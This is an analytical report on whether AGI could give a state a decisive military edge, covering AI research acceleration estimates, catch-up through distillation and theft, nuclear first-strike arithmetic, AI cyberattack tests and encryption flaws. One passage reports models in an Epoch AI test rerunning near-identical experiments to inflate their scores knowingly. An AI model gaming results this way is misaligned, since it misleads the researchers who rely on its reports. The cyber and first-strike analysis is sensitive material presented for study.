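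$$(\text{research labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{computing power for experiments})^{0.45}.$$

Doubling the labour alone would then speed up progress by only about 46 percent. If better AI supplied more labour but no more experiments, each doubling would take $2^{1/r-0.55}$ times as long as the one before. With $r$ at 1.2, that factor is 1.22, so progress would slow down. Progress would speed up only if $r$ were above about 1.8.

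This is probably too pessimistic, because many experiments need less computing power when software is more efficient, and companies keep buying computers. But it means that even knowing $r$ is exactly 1.2 would not settle whether an explosion is coming.

### What a six-month lead amounts to

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by "time horizon". A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) traces the best models' time horizon from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024 and 6 hours in 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that time horizons were doubling about every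 3.6 months.

At that pace, a six-month lead makes the leader's time horizon about 3.2 times as long as its rival's ($2^{6/3.6}$). If the leader's model has a time horizon of 27 hours, the rival's model has a time horizon of about 8.5 hours. A year later, both are about ten times as long, at roughly 270 and 86 hours. The difference in hours has grown, but the ratio is still about 3.2 and the rival is still six months behind.

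If both countries follow the same path, the lead in months stays constant, and the efficiency ratio between them widens only when progress accelerates. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, a six-month lead would mean a factor of about 10. In the table's example with $r$ at 1.2, a six-month lead starts as a factor of 2 in efficiency and grows to about 6 by the tenth doubling. With $r$ at 0.7, the efficiency advantage from the same lead shrinks to about 5 percent.

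These ratios don't measure military power. A model that can do 27-hour programming tasks isn't necessarily 3.2 times better at finding submarines than one that can do 8.5-hour tasks. It might be no better, or it might find submarines that the other model always misses.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best evidence that the loop has begun comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked inside the company for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic.

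METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the tests give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. According to METR, that figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than others are.

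METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR's independence makes the estimate more credible than a company's own claim, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment.

Doubling overall progress would require a much larger speed-up in research labour. Cotra (2026), who works for METR but had no part in the assessment, works backwards from METR's figure in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Overall capability depends on better software and more training compute. If the two contributed equally before and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for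 this software speed-up.

Cotra then assumes that labour and experiments matter equally in finding better software. If the supply of computers didn't change, labour would have to speed up by the square of that range, or four to nine times. Because the easiest ideas would also run out faster, Cotra estimates that Anthropic needs a speed-up of perhaps ten times today. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

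This agreement is weak support because people are poor judges of their own speed. In a survey by METR (2026), participants typically said that AI tools made them three times faster but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Counting code isn't a reliable way to measure the speedup either. METR (2026) also modelled an eightfold rise in researchers' code output. If code is useful only alongside other kinds of research work, coding itself may have become at least 23 times faster, with researchers spending the time saved on other tasks.

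Tadepalli gives a different reason to doubt that AI labour explains most of the acceleration. When researchers become more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for their experiments. In Greenblatt's model, doubling software progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour if computing power stays fixed, but only twice as much if computing power also doubles. After allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration, but computing power for experiments is a separate input.

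In October, Google reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen steadily. AI wrote most of the production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google attributed its new model's above-trend score to more computing power and investment.

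However, in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, whom The News International described as Google DeepMind's chief, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Either the situation changed quickly, or he was counting help that Google did not consider significant in its safety report. A measured index is better evidence than a remark in an interview, but it is slower to show recent changes.

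### What AI cannot yet do alone

The formula for $r$ assumes that AI does all the research. Results from tests of whether it can do so are much less impressive than METR's figures for Anthropic.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Researchers had recently published a training method in which a model learns from its own past mistakes. Epoch AI asked two models that had never seen the paper to invent an equally good method. Each model had 3,000 hours on AI chips and no internet access.

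The method produced by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after Epoch AI accounted for how much it slowed training. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved almost no gain. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance gave them a better score, even though they knew this would inflate their results. A laboratory that relied on such results would waste time on methods that don't work, so people had to check everything.

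Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better but still fell short of the original result. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, as is coming up with them.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, by the same team as *AI as Normal Technology*, found much the same. The team gave AI agents the main research questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing power. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are too few to give a reliable failure rate.

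METR's tests of judgment had similar results. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on Epoch AI's own work tasks.

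The acceleration may be limited to work that computers can check. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures that focus on programming and mathematics, and cautioned that other abilities may not have sped up as much. But a lot of AI research is programming, so even a narrow improvement can help researchers build the next model.

These failures are consistent with METR's estimate, because AI can make human researchers much faster even if it can't finish a project without them. METR found that AI can't yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers at Anthropic saw signs that this might change soon.

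### A faster pace or an explosion?

A doubling of speed would become an explosion only if the speed kept rising. If every leading developer moved to 1.9 times the old pace and stayed there, a six-month lead would grow to equal about eleven months of progress at the old pace, then stop growing.

A difference in speed between rivals matters more. If one developer progressed at 1.9 times the old pace while another stayed at the old pace, the first would gain nearly eleven months of old-pace progress on the second every year. Anthropic and Google may be in roughly this position, if METR's estimate and Google's October finding are both right. But the two results are based on different measures of progress, so the comparison is uncertain.

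Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds this plausible and points out that METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, and one year of faster progress is too little to show that progress will keep accelerating.

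But forecasters have recently underestimated the speed-up. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by July, although METR agreed that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe. An explosion within a year or two therefore seems possible, but the public evidence doesn't show that one has started.

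### How followers catch up

By December 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were Chinese and some months behind the leading American models. Epoch AI estimated in January that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. At today's pace, a seven-month lead means a time horizon nearly four times as long. The average is a poor guide to the current gap between each country's best systems, because it covers a period of slower progress and includes only models that companies have made public.

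A follower doesn't have to repeat all of the leader's work. It can read published research, and just knowing that something is possible helps it decide where to look. It can also train its own model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale through fake accounts.

Epoch AI's test suggests that copying a method from a published paper is harder than it sounds, since models that had probably read about the method still couldn't match it. A human team might do better, but it would also have to work out details that the paper left out. Distillation is also limited, because it can pass on what a model does but reveals little about how to train the next one.

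Theft is much quicker, because anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the finished model. In 2024 RAND researchers identified 38 ways of attacking the security of model weights.

The theft that Aschenbrenner feared might not keep the two countries equal for long. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China about 15 percent. In Greenblatt's model, that fivefold advantage in computing power, with the same labour, would about double the rate of software progress. Suppose China stole the best American model, and American AI then doubled in ability every 3.6 months while China's doubled every 7.2 months. After a year the American model would again be ahead by a factor of 3.2, the same as a six-month lead today.

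This calculation treats each country as a single laboratory, although several American companies split the country's chips and use many of them to serve customers. China could also concentrate its chips on one project, or steal another model a year later. A single theft would matter most just before the leader could turn its advantage into power, because the leader might then have no time to rebuild its lead.

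### What could keep a leader ahead

Computing power is harder to copy than software. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and these controls limit China's ability to train new models and to run the experiments that lead to them. Smuggling and Chinese-made chips weaken the controls, and scarcity gives Chinese developers a reason to make their software more efficient.

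If a shortage of computing power for experiments seriously limits AI research, an intelligence explosion is less likely, but the country with more chips can keep its lead for longer. An explosion is more likely if clever software matters more, but a rival can then catch up quickly by stealing or rediscovering that software. A lead is most likely to last if software improves very fast but still needs enormous numbers of chips.

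Segal argues that this combination would leave countries outside the top two with no chance of catching up. It could do the same to China, but China has strengths that its share of chips doesn't reflect. According to Segal, China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, though many of them work in the United States.

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models how a nation's AI depends on chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers. A country with plenty of chips may still have to wait for power stations or cooling systems, and each shortage takes a different length of time to fix. Clancy and Naugle expect a country's AI to grow quickly at first and then level off as these resources run short, so a leader might slow down while its rival is still growing. Their model is qualitative and doesn't estimate when this would happen. Rivals can also sabotage each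 other's resources.

Leaders can also keep their best systems private. Mowshowitz notes that the acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when its unreleased models are included, and that the case is weaker with public models alone. A company can use an unreleased model for its own research, while competitors cannot distil it or study its behaviour. Anthropic's redactions were also meant to keep information from competitors.

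Secrecy doesn't stop others from making the same discovery. Anthropic's paper on the Exponential Time Hypothesis reports that an internal Claude model found the core of a refutation in October, the same month that OpenAI released its own. One American company's lead over another may therefore last only weeks in some areas. A Chinese laboratory with fewer chips might take longer, but it would face the same problems and could start from much of the same published research.

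Secrecy also makes a lead harder to measure. If the strongest models are hidden, a country that compares public models may think it is seven months behind when the real gap is twelve. The leader could also overestimate its lead, because its rival may have hidden models too. Either government could then miss a real lead or act on one that doesn't exist.

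## Could AGI defeat nuclear deterrence?

A lead in AI, however long it lasts, is decisive only if the leader can use it against rivals with nuclear weapons. This is the hardest test of the claim that AGI would be militarily decisive, because several of the countries with the most to lose from an American or Chinese victory in AI can destroy an enemy's cities. While they keep that ability, the leader can't safely threaten their survival. If AGI takes it away, little else can stop the leader. Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) accept both points in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, first published in Foreign Affairs, and think deterrence will probably hold.

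### Punishment without victory

For most of history, a state had to defeat an enemy's army before it could do the most harm to the enemy's people. In his chapter of the September 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon follows the strategist Thomas Schelling in arguing that nuclear weapons changed this. The size of the explosion matters less than a state's ability to destroy cities without first winning a battle, even when it is losing the war.

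Fearon's example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons existed, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. North Korea's nuclear weapons now make it fairly safe from invasion without such protection. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they have not helped it stop Kim Jong Un from building his. Winter-Levy and Lalwani put the American economy at almost 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. If AGI tripled American output, the ratio would be almost 3,000, and it is hard to see how that would weaken North Korea's deterrent.

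Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. Kim probably cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him.

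North Korea is an imperfect example because its conventional missiles can also hit Seoul, and nobody invaded it in the half-century before its first nuclear test. Russia may be a better one. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, yet the United States has little power over Russia on matters that Russia considers vital.

Fearon expects that the first army to use AGI well could take marginal territory from a nuclear-armed opponent that didn't care enough to risk nuclear war over it. Taiwan is more dangerous, because both sides might accept a high risk of nuclear war over it.

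AGI could defeat nuclear deterrence by making a disarming first strike possible or by providing a near-perfect defence against nuclear attack. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably make such a strike possible. Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to do either.

### Finding submarines and trucks

Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find. In a 2026 interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy explained that seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines, and modern ones are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that scan for surface wakes. But the attacker would have to follow every submarine at the same time, because a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads.

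In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) is more optimistic about finding submarines. A large fleet of radar satellites might spot the wakes of moving submarines, and satellites with lasers might detect even stationary ones at depths of up to 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then have to follow the submarines, because the satellites would sight them only occasionally.

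Countries with missile submarines can respond by jamming sensors, playing recorded submarine noise through underwater speakers, or keeping their submarines close to home, where they can guard them. Fearon also relays a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, beyond the reach of an enemy navy.

States don't always respond quickly, however. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was sometimes good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. According to Winter-Levy, the tracking was never good enough for a disarming strike. Still, the Soviet Union was slow to fix this weakness in the weapons it most needed to hide.

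Russia and China also keep missiles on large trucks, which hide in tunnels or under bridges and tend to move at night or under cloud. AI is better suited to finding these, because the United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and China parades its launchers, which provides pictures for training. The attacker doesn't need a truck's exact position, since it can bombard the whole area where the truck might be. Better AI would shrink that area and reduce the number of warheads needed.

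Many defences against this are cheap. A country can hang nets over roads, build dummy trucks and tell its crews to use their radios less. It can also make the trucks faster. On open ground, a truck that moves twice as fast could be anywhere in an area four times as large by the time the warheads arrive. None of these measures requires AI as good as the attacker's, although a country could also use AI to plant false information for enemy analysts to find.

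### Cutting off the order to fire

An attacker might instead try to block the order to retaliate. Fearon points out that this would only gain time. The missiles would still exist, so the attacker would have to destroy them or overthrow the enemy government before it restored communications.

Even a delay would be hard to achieve. The American command network has more than 150 systems, and some command bunkers in China, Russia and the United States lie at least 700 metres underground. A cyberattack would probably need lasting access to the enemy's networks, which the enemy might discover and treat as the start of a nuclear attack. For the same reason, the attacker can't test its software on the real target.

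States can disconnect critical systems from outside networks, and Fearon suggests combining encryption with paper tables of random codes. If each code is used only once, even a superintelligence has no pattern to find. Some countries have also planned for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system, often called Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically if it detected the loss of the leadership.

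Outsiders nevertheless know least about this part of the debate. Countries keep the details of these networks secret, and many are replacing old analogue equipment with digital systems that may have new flaws. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten command systems. Pimpale doubts that AI could hack early-warning systems outright, but thinks it could confuse or delay them.

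### The arithmetic of a first strike

If an attacker has the same independent chance $p$ of destroying each of a country's 50 hidden launchers, the chance of destroying all 50 is $p^{50}$.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 50 | Average number left |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 2.5 |
| 99% | 61% | 0.5 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 0.05 |
| 99.98% | 99% | 0.01 |

If a country has 50 launchers, an attack with a 99 percent chance of destroying each one still has about a 39 percent chance of leaving at least one intact. With 200 launchers, that chance rises to about 87 percent.

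These figures assume that the attack on each launcher succeeds or fails independently, which may make the overall attack look harder than it is. If all 50 launchers use the same radio or the same software, one flaw could disable them together. If the whole attack relies on one such flaw and has a 95 percent chance of working, the chance of disabling all 50 launchers is 95 percent instead of 8 percent. The average number left is still 2.5, but only because all 50 survive in the other 5 percent of cases.

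An AGI good at finding flaws shared by many weapons would be more dangerous than one good only at finding missile trucks. Having several kinds of weapon on separate networks reduces this danger, because a flaw in the trucks' radios won't disable a submarine. Britain has only submarines, so it has less of this protection. Shared errors can also ruin an attack, because a dummy truck that fools the attacker's AI once may fool it everywhere.

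The attacker also has to trust its own estimate of $p$. If its analysts think $p$ is equally likely to be 99 or 95 percent, the chance of destroying all 50 separate launchers is only about 34 percent. Fearon doubts that even AGI could estimate the odds reliably, because the attack involves thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse against the real enemy. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani asked whether a president told that an AI had found every Chinese nuclear weapon would believe it, let alone act on it. Weisiger finds it almost impossible to imagine a rational leader trying when even one weapon might get through.

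### Missile defence

The attacker doesn't have to destroy every launcher if it can shoot down the missiles that remain. Suppose again that it has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of the 50 launchers, and that each launcher carries one warhead. If its defences stop 90 percent of the warheads, each launcher has a 0.5 percent chance of hitting a city. If the interceptions are also independent, the chance that no warhead gets through rises from 8 to 78 percent.

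This combination threatens deterrence more than either part does alone, but it works much less well against submarines. If one submarine escapes and fires 200 warheads at a defence that stops 99 percent of them, two will get through on average.

Stopping 90 percent would be a remarkable achievement. A defence has to detect the launch, follow missiles that travel at about 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys and hit them, all in less than 30 minutes. AI could help with prediction and spotting decoys, and might help design lighter interceptors. But it would have to learn what the decoys look like from tests that the enemy can hide or distort. According to Winter-Levy, the United States has discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

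Pimpale expects AI to make the biggest difference to cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the side with the missiles can always afford to build more. Pimpale argues that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s by automating design, paperwork and other mental work. In one example, the country leading in AI pays $100,000 for each interceptor, while its rival still pays $1 million for each missile.

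That example needs a hundredfold saving. With a tenfold saving, an interceptor would cost $1 million, the same as the missile, and decoys would still be cheaper. Even a tenfold saving looks difficult on Pimpale's evidence, which comes from the accounts of two rocket companies. Research and administration make up about half to two-thirds of their spending, so if AI did all of that for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper parts and manufacturing. That is possible, since some satellite instruments cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. But a rival only months behind would have cheaper engineering too, and if its missiles also cost a tenth as much, an interceptor would again cost ten times as much as a missile.

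A missile shield would also leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly out of concern about American missile defences. Fearon thinks a desperate state might smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy's country, much as criminals smuggle drugs. This would make a perfect missile defence less valuable, but a government that discovered a foreign nuclear weapon in one of its ports might well go to war.

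### Are some problems too hard for any computer?

Edward Geist of RAND goes further than most sceptics, arguing in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that even a very powerful computer can't be relied on to find all of an enemy's hidden forces. Lin (2025) explains Geist's two reasons in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of the book.

One problem is that the AI's data may be false. If a sensor reports a launcher in a forest, there might be a real launcher, a dummy or nothing at all. The AI has to judge which reports to trust, but the data it would use to do so may be unreliable too.

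The other reason is computational complexity, or how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. If an AI has 100 doubtful reports and each may be true or false, there are $2^{100}$ combinations, or about $10^{30}$. More sensors rule out some combinations but also add reports to reconcile. If the trucks move every few hours, the AI has to finish within that time for its answer to be useful.

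Lin admires the book but points out two gaps in this second argument. First, the results from computer science apply to the worst cases, which a commander may never face. Second, a computer can often find a nearly perfect answer much faster than a perfect one. That helps a general who wants to hit most of an enemy's tanks, but it is less useful to one who has to hit every launcher.

Other critics reject the whole approach. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, argues that it ignores how much a small advantage in intelligence can matter and what extra resources can do. *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that complexity theory mostly concerns methods that must work on every possible version of a problem. An AI looking for 50 trucks on known roads has a much narrower task. Winter-Levy agrees with Geist that deterrence will probably survive, but isn't sure that these problems are impossible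 for very advanced AI.

Experts can also be wrong about how quickly a problem can be solved. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, although Fortnow expects the new algorithm never to beat existing methods in practice.

Geist's point about false data is more convincing. If a dummy truck looks exactly like a real one to every sensor, a faster algorithm won't tell them apart. AI can also design better dummies. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes Geist's idea that AI might become a "fog of war machine" that helps the side that is hiding. Lin notes that this side also has the advantage of knowing its own weapons, so it can simulate an attack and test which tricks work, while the attacker has to guess.

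In *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (RAND, 2025), Geist and Alvin Moon propose a preliminary framework for finding the fundamental limits of AGI. Fearon cites their discussion of physics and complexity and adds that AGI could not travel faster than light, predict a general's private coin toss, or say years in advance whether a particular war will happen.

### An AGI without known limits

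Fearon writes that people arguing about superintelligence tend to answer each countermeasure with another imagined AGI ability. If a state disconnects its command network, they suggest that AGI could brainwash the operators. If states smuggle bombs past a missile shield, they say AGI will detect the smugglers. He admits that he has no answer to an AI that can control people's minds, but he thinks such guesses are useless for policy. If AGI could do anything, no defence would help, and it would make little sense to race for it, because nobody could trust their own government with that much power.

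That is a sensible way to plan, but it doesn't show what a real superintelligence could do. A careful physicist in 1930 could have correctly listed many things that no weapon would ever do and still not have foreseen the atomic bomb, because nobody discovered nuclear fission until 1938.

Speed is a more concrete problem, because almost every countermeasure takes time, even nets and dummy trucks. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than other states can adapt. If it does, an arsenal that was safe a year earlier may be vulnerable for a time.

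Such a period is most dangerous if the weaker side doesn't know about it. A rival would notice thousands of new satellites or interceptors and would probably have years to respond. It might not notice if the United States got much better at analysing the satellite images it already collects. An unnoticed breakthrough is more plausible against missiles on trucks than against submarines, because tracking submarines would probably require many new sensors at sea. China and Russia keep a smaller share of their warheads on submarines than the United States does, so they have more reason to worry about a sudden American breakthrough than the United States has to worry about one of theirs.

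But the leading country would have to act during that period. Its armed forces would need to check the AI's findings, plan attacks on hundreds of targets and persuade a president to start a nuclear war. Winter-Levy expects these steps to take much longer than the technical breakthrough. If they take a year and the rival can move its trucks and build dummies in six months, the attack will come too late.

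### A weaker deterrent

AGI could make the world more dangerous even if it never makes a disarming strike reliable. For example, it might let a country destroy 90 percent of a rival's nuclear weapons. Many academics think this would change little, because the other 10 percent would still be devastating. The US government, however, has long held that losing twenty cities is much worse than losing two, a view known as damage limitation. On that view, a partial advantage could make American threats more believable.

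Fearon thinks a planned attack would remain unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. Suppose a leader expects to lose 20 cities if the rival strikes first, 19 if the leader strikes first, and none if both wait. A leader who cares only about these losses would strike first only if the chance of a rival attack seemed higher than 95 percent. If better AI cuts the losses from striking first from 19 cities to 5, that threshold falls to 25 percent. The rival can do the same calculation, which gives it a reason to strike even sooner.

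States can restore their deterrents, but some ways of doing so are dangerous. According to Winter-Levy and Lalwani, a country that fears losing its missiles to an attack might build more warheads, make its missile trucks drive faster, or let junior officers launch without waiting for orders. It might also shorten the procedure for retaliation, which would leave less time to recognise a false alarm. They think the danger of accidents would be greatest in countries with less money and experience, such as India and Pakistan.

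Fear of losing the ability to retaliate could by itself make nuclear escalation more likely. Retired US general John Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI able to find submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence that it can retaliate. Horowitz (2026) argues that states with less of this confidence are more likely to use AI in ways that raise the risk of escalation at machine speed. A country that wants its rival to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons therefore has some reason not to threaten that rival's submarines.

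## Could AGI win wars by cyberattack, better weapons or persuasion?

Nuclear weapons protect a state's survival, but most countries don't have any, and those that do are unlikely to use them over a minor loss. A country with AGI might therefore win a great deal without threatening a nuclear power's existence. It could disable an enemy's computers, fight with better weapons, or persuade the enemy's people to give up.

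Current AI is already used to some extent for cyberattacks, better weapons and persuasion, so we can compare the strong claims about AGI with its record. We can learn more from that record about limits outside the AI, such as the supply of bombs, than about how skilled a future system could become.

### Hacking and repair

The strong claims about cyberattack are Mitre's "splendid first cyber strike" and Aschenbrenner's superintelligence that could shut down a rival's forces.

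AI helps both attackers and defenders because it can read enormous amounts of software and notice mistakes. An attacker can use a mistake to break in, and the software's owner can fix it. If both find it on the same day, the outcome depends on who acts first. Suppose attackers need ten days to exploit a flaw and a hospital takes 30 days to install the repair. The hospital is exposed for 20 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the hospital is exposed for 29 days. If AI also cuts the hospital's repair time to two days, the hospital is exposed for only one day.

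Attackers have found it easier to use this speed. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) cites Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who argues that an attack either works or doesn't, which gives an automated tool a clear signal. Defenders have no such signal, and they work on live systems, where a bad repair can cause the shutdown they wanted to prevent, so a person has to approve each step.

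The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The median Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so ten thousand runs would cost about $1.7 million, roughly as much as one cruise missile.

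AISI switched off the model's safeguards for the test, so ordinary users would not get the same results. In an earlier report, AISI noted that its simulated networks had no defenders trying to throw the intruder out. The security company Irregular tested models on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6.2's predecessor solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top "Elite" class. A well-guarded military network may be closer in difficulty to that class than to an ordinary company's network.

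Real attacks have been less impressive than the tests. In November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the attackers' noisy tools were easy to detect. The NCSC thinks standard good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen.

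Software flaws are also being fixed faster. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*, reports that developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month. In early November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. But a fix protects only those who install it. The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

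A more lasting defence is to prove that a program has no flaws of a certain kind. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written computer-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs. Human experts once needed 20 person-years to verify a single operating-system kernel, seL4.

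If such proofs become practical for most software, AGI could help defenders more than attackers, since even a superintelligence can't exploit an error that isn't there. But the proofs so far are narrow. One shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Such proofs also don't protect against stolen passwords. When AI models accidentally reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, they mostly got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

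To win a war, a cyberattack also has to last long enough for the army to use it. If it shuts down air defences for four days and the invasion takes three weeks, the attacker needs new ways to disable them for the other 17 days. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, accepts that a country could gain a great deal in the short run if it could clear every intruder from its own systems while disabling the enemy's, but he doesn't know whether that is realistic. He thinks that if both sides could get into each other's systems, commanders would trust their own equipment less, which might make them slightly less willing to attack.

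A lead in hacking may not last long either. AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. The comparison doesn't cover the latest jump in ability, so the current gap could be wider.

### Weaknesses in encryption

The cryptographic discoveries announced in December 2026 look more like a wonder weapon, because they came suddenly and affect many systems at once. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that keep internet traffic secure. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they were there long before any AI found them.

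The companies did not name any algorithm and said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public. They also said the weaknesses do not affect the US government's newer post-quantum encryption standards, which use different mathematics and should withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to these standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

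Official warnings were harder to interpret. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. On the same day, three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a statement that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Both claims could be true if the weaknesses are serious but hard to exploit, though outsiders can't check whether that is the case.

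New cryptography can fail too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed for the post-quantum era. The attack affected no system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks AI has become good at this work at an ideal time, because the world is still choosing its new cryptographic schemes. The timing would no longer help if AI could break all of them.

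A government that found such a weakness first and kept quiet might be able to read a rival's messages for years. But two companies found weaknesses separately at about the same time, which suggests that a government could not count on being the only one to know for long. The rival can also change its encryption, although this takes time and does not protect messages already recorded. Even a large intelligence advantage does not win a war by itself. Britain began to read many German messages in 1940 and still needed five years and powerful allies to defeat Germany.

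### Fast targeting in Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026 is the best evidence of what AI can add to a bombing campaign. The American military chose targets with the help of Palantir's Maven. Lacey (2026) writes in *Humanity's Last Order* that Maven made targeting five times faster and that adding Claude made it another ten times faster, which is a combined factor of 50.

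Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Lacey counts over 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Strikes and targets are not quite the same unit, but the average was clearly far below the peak. Something other than the speed of choosing targets probably limited the pace, such as the number of aircraft and bombs or a shortage of targets worth hitting.

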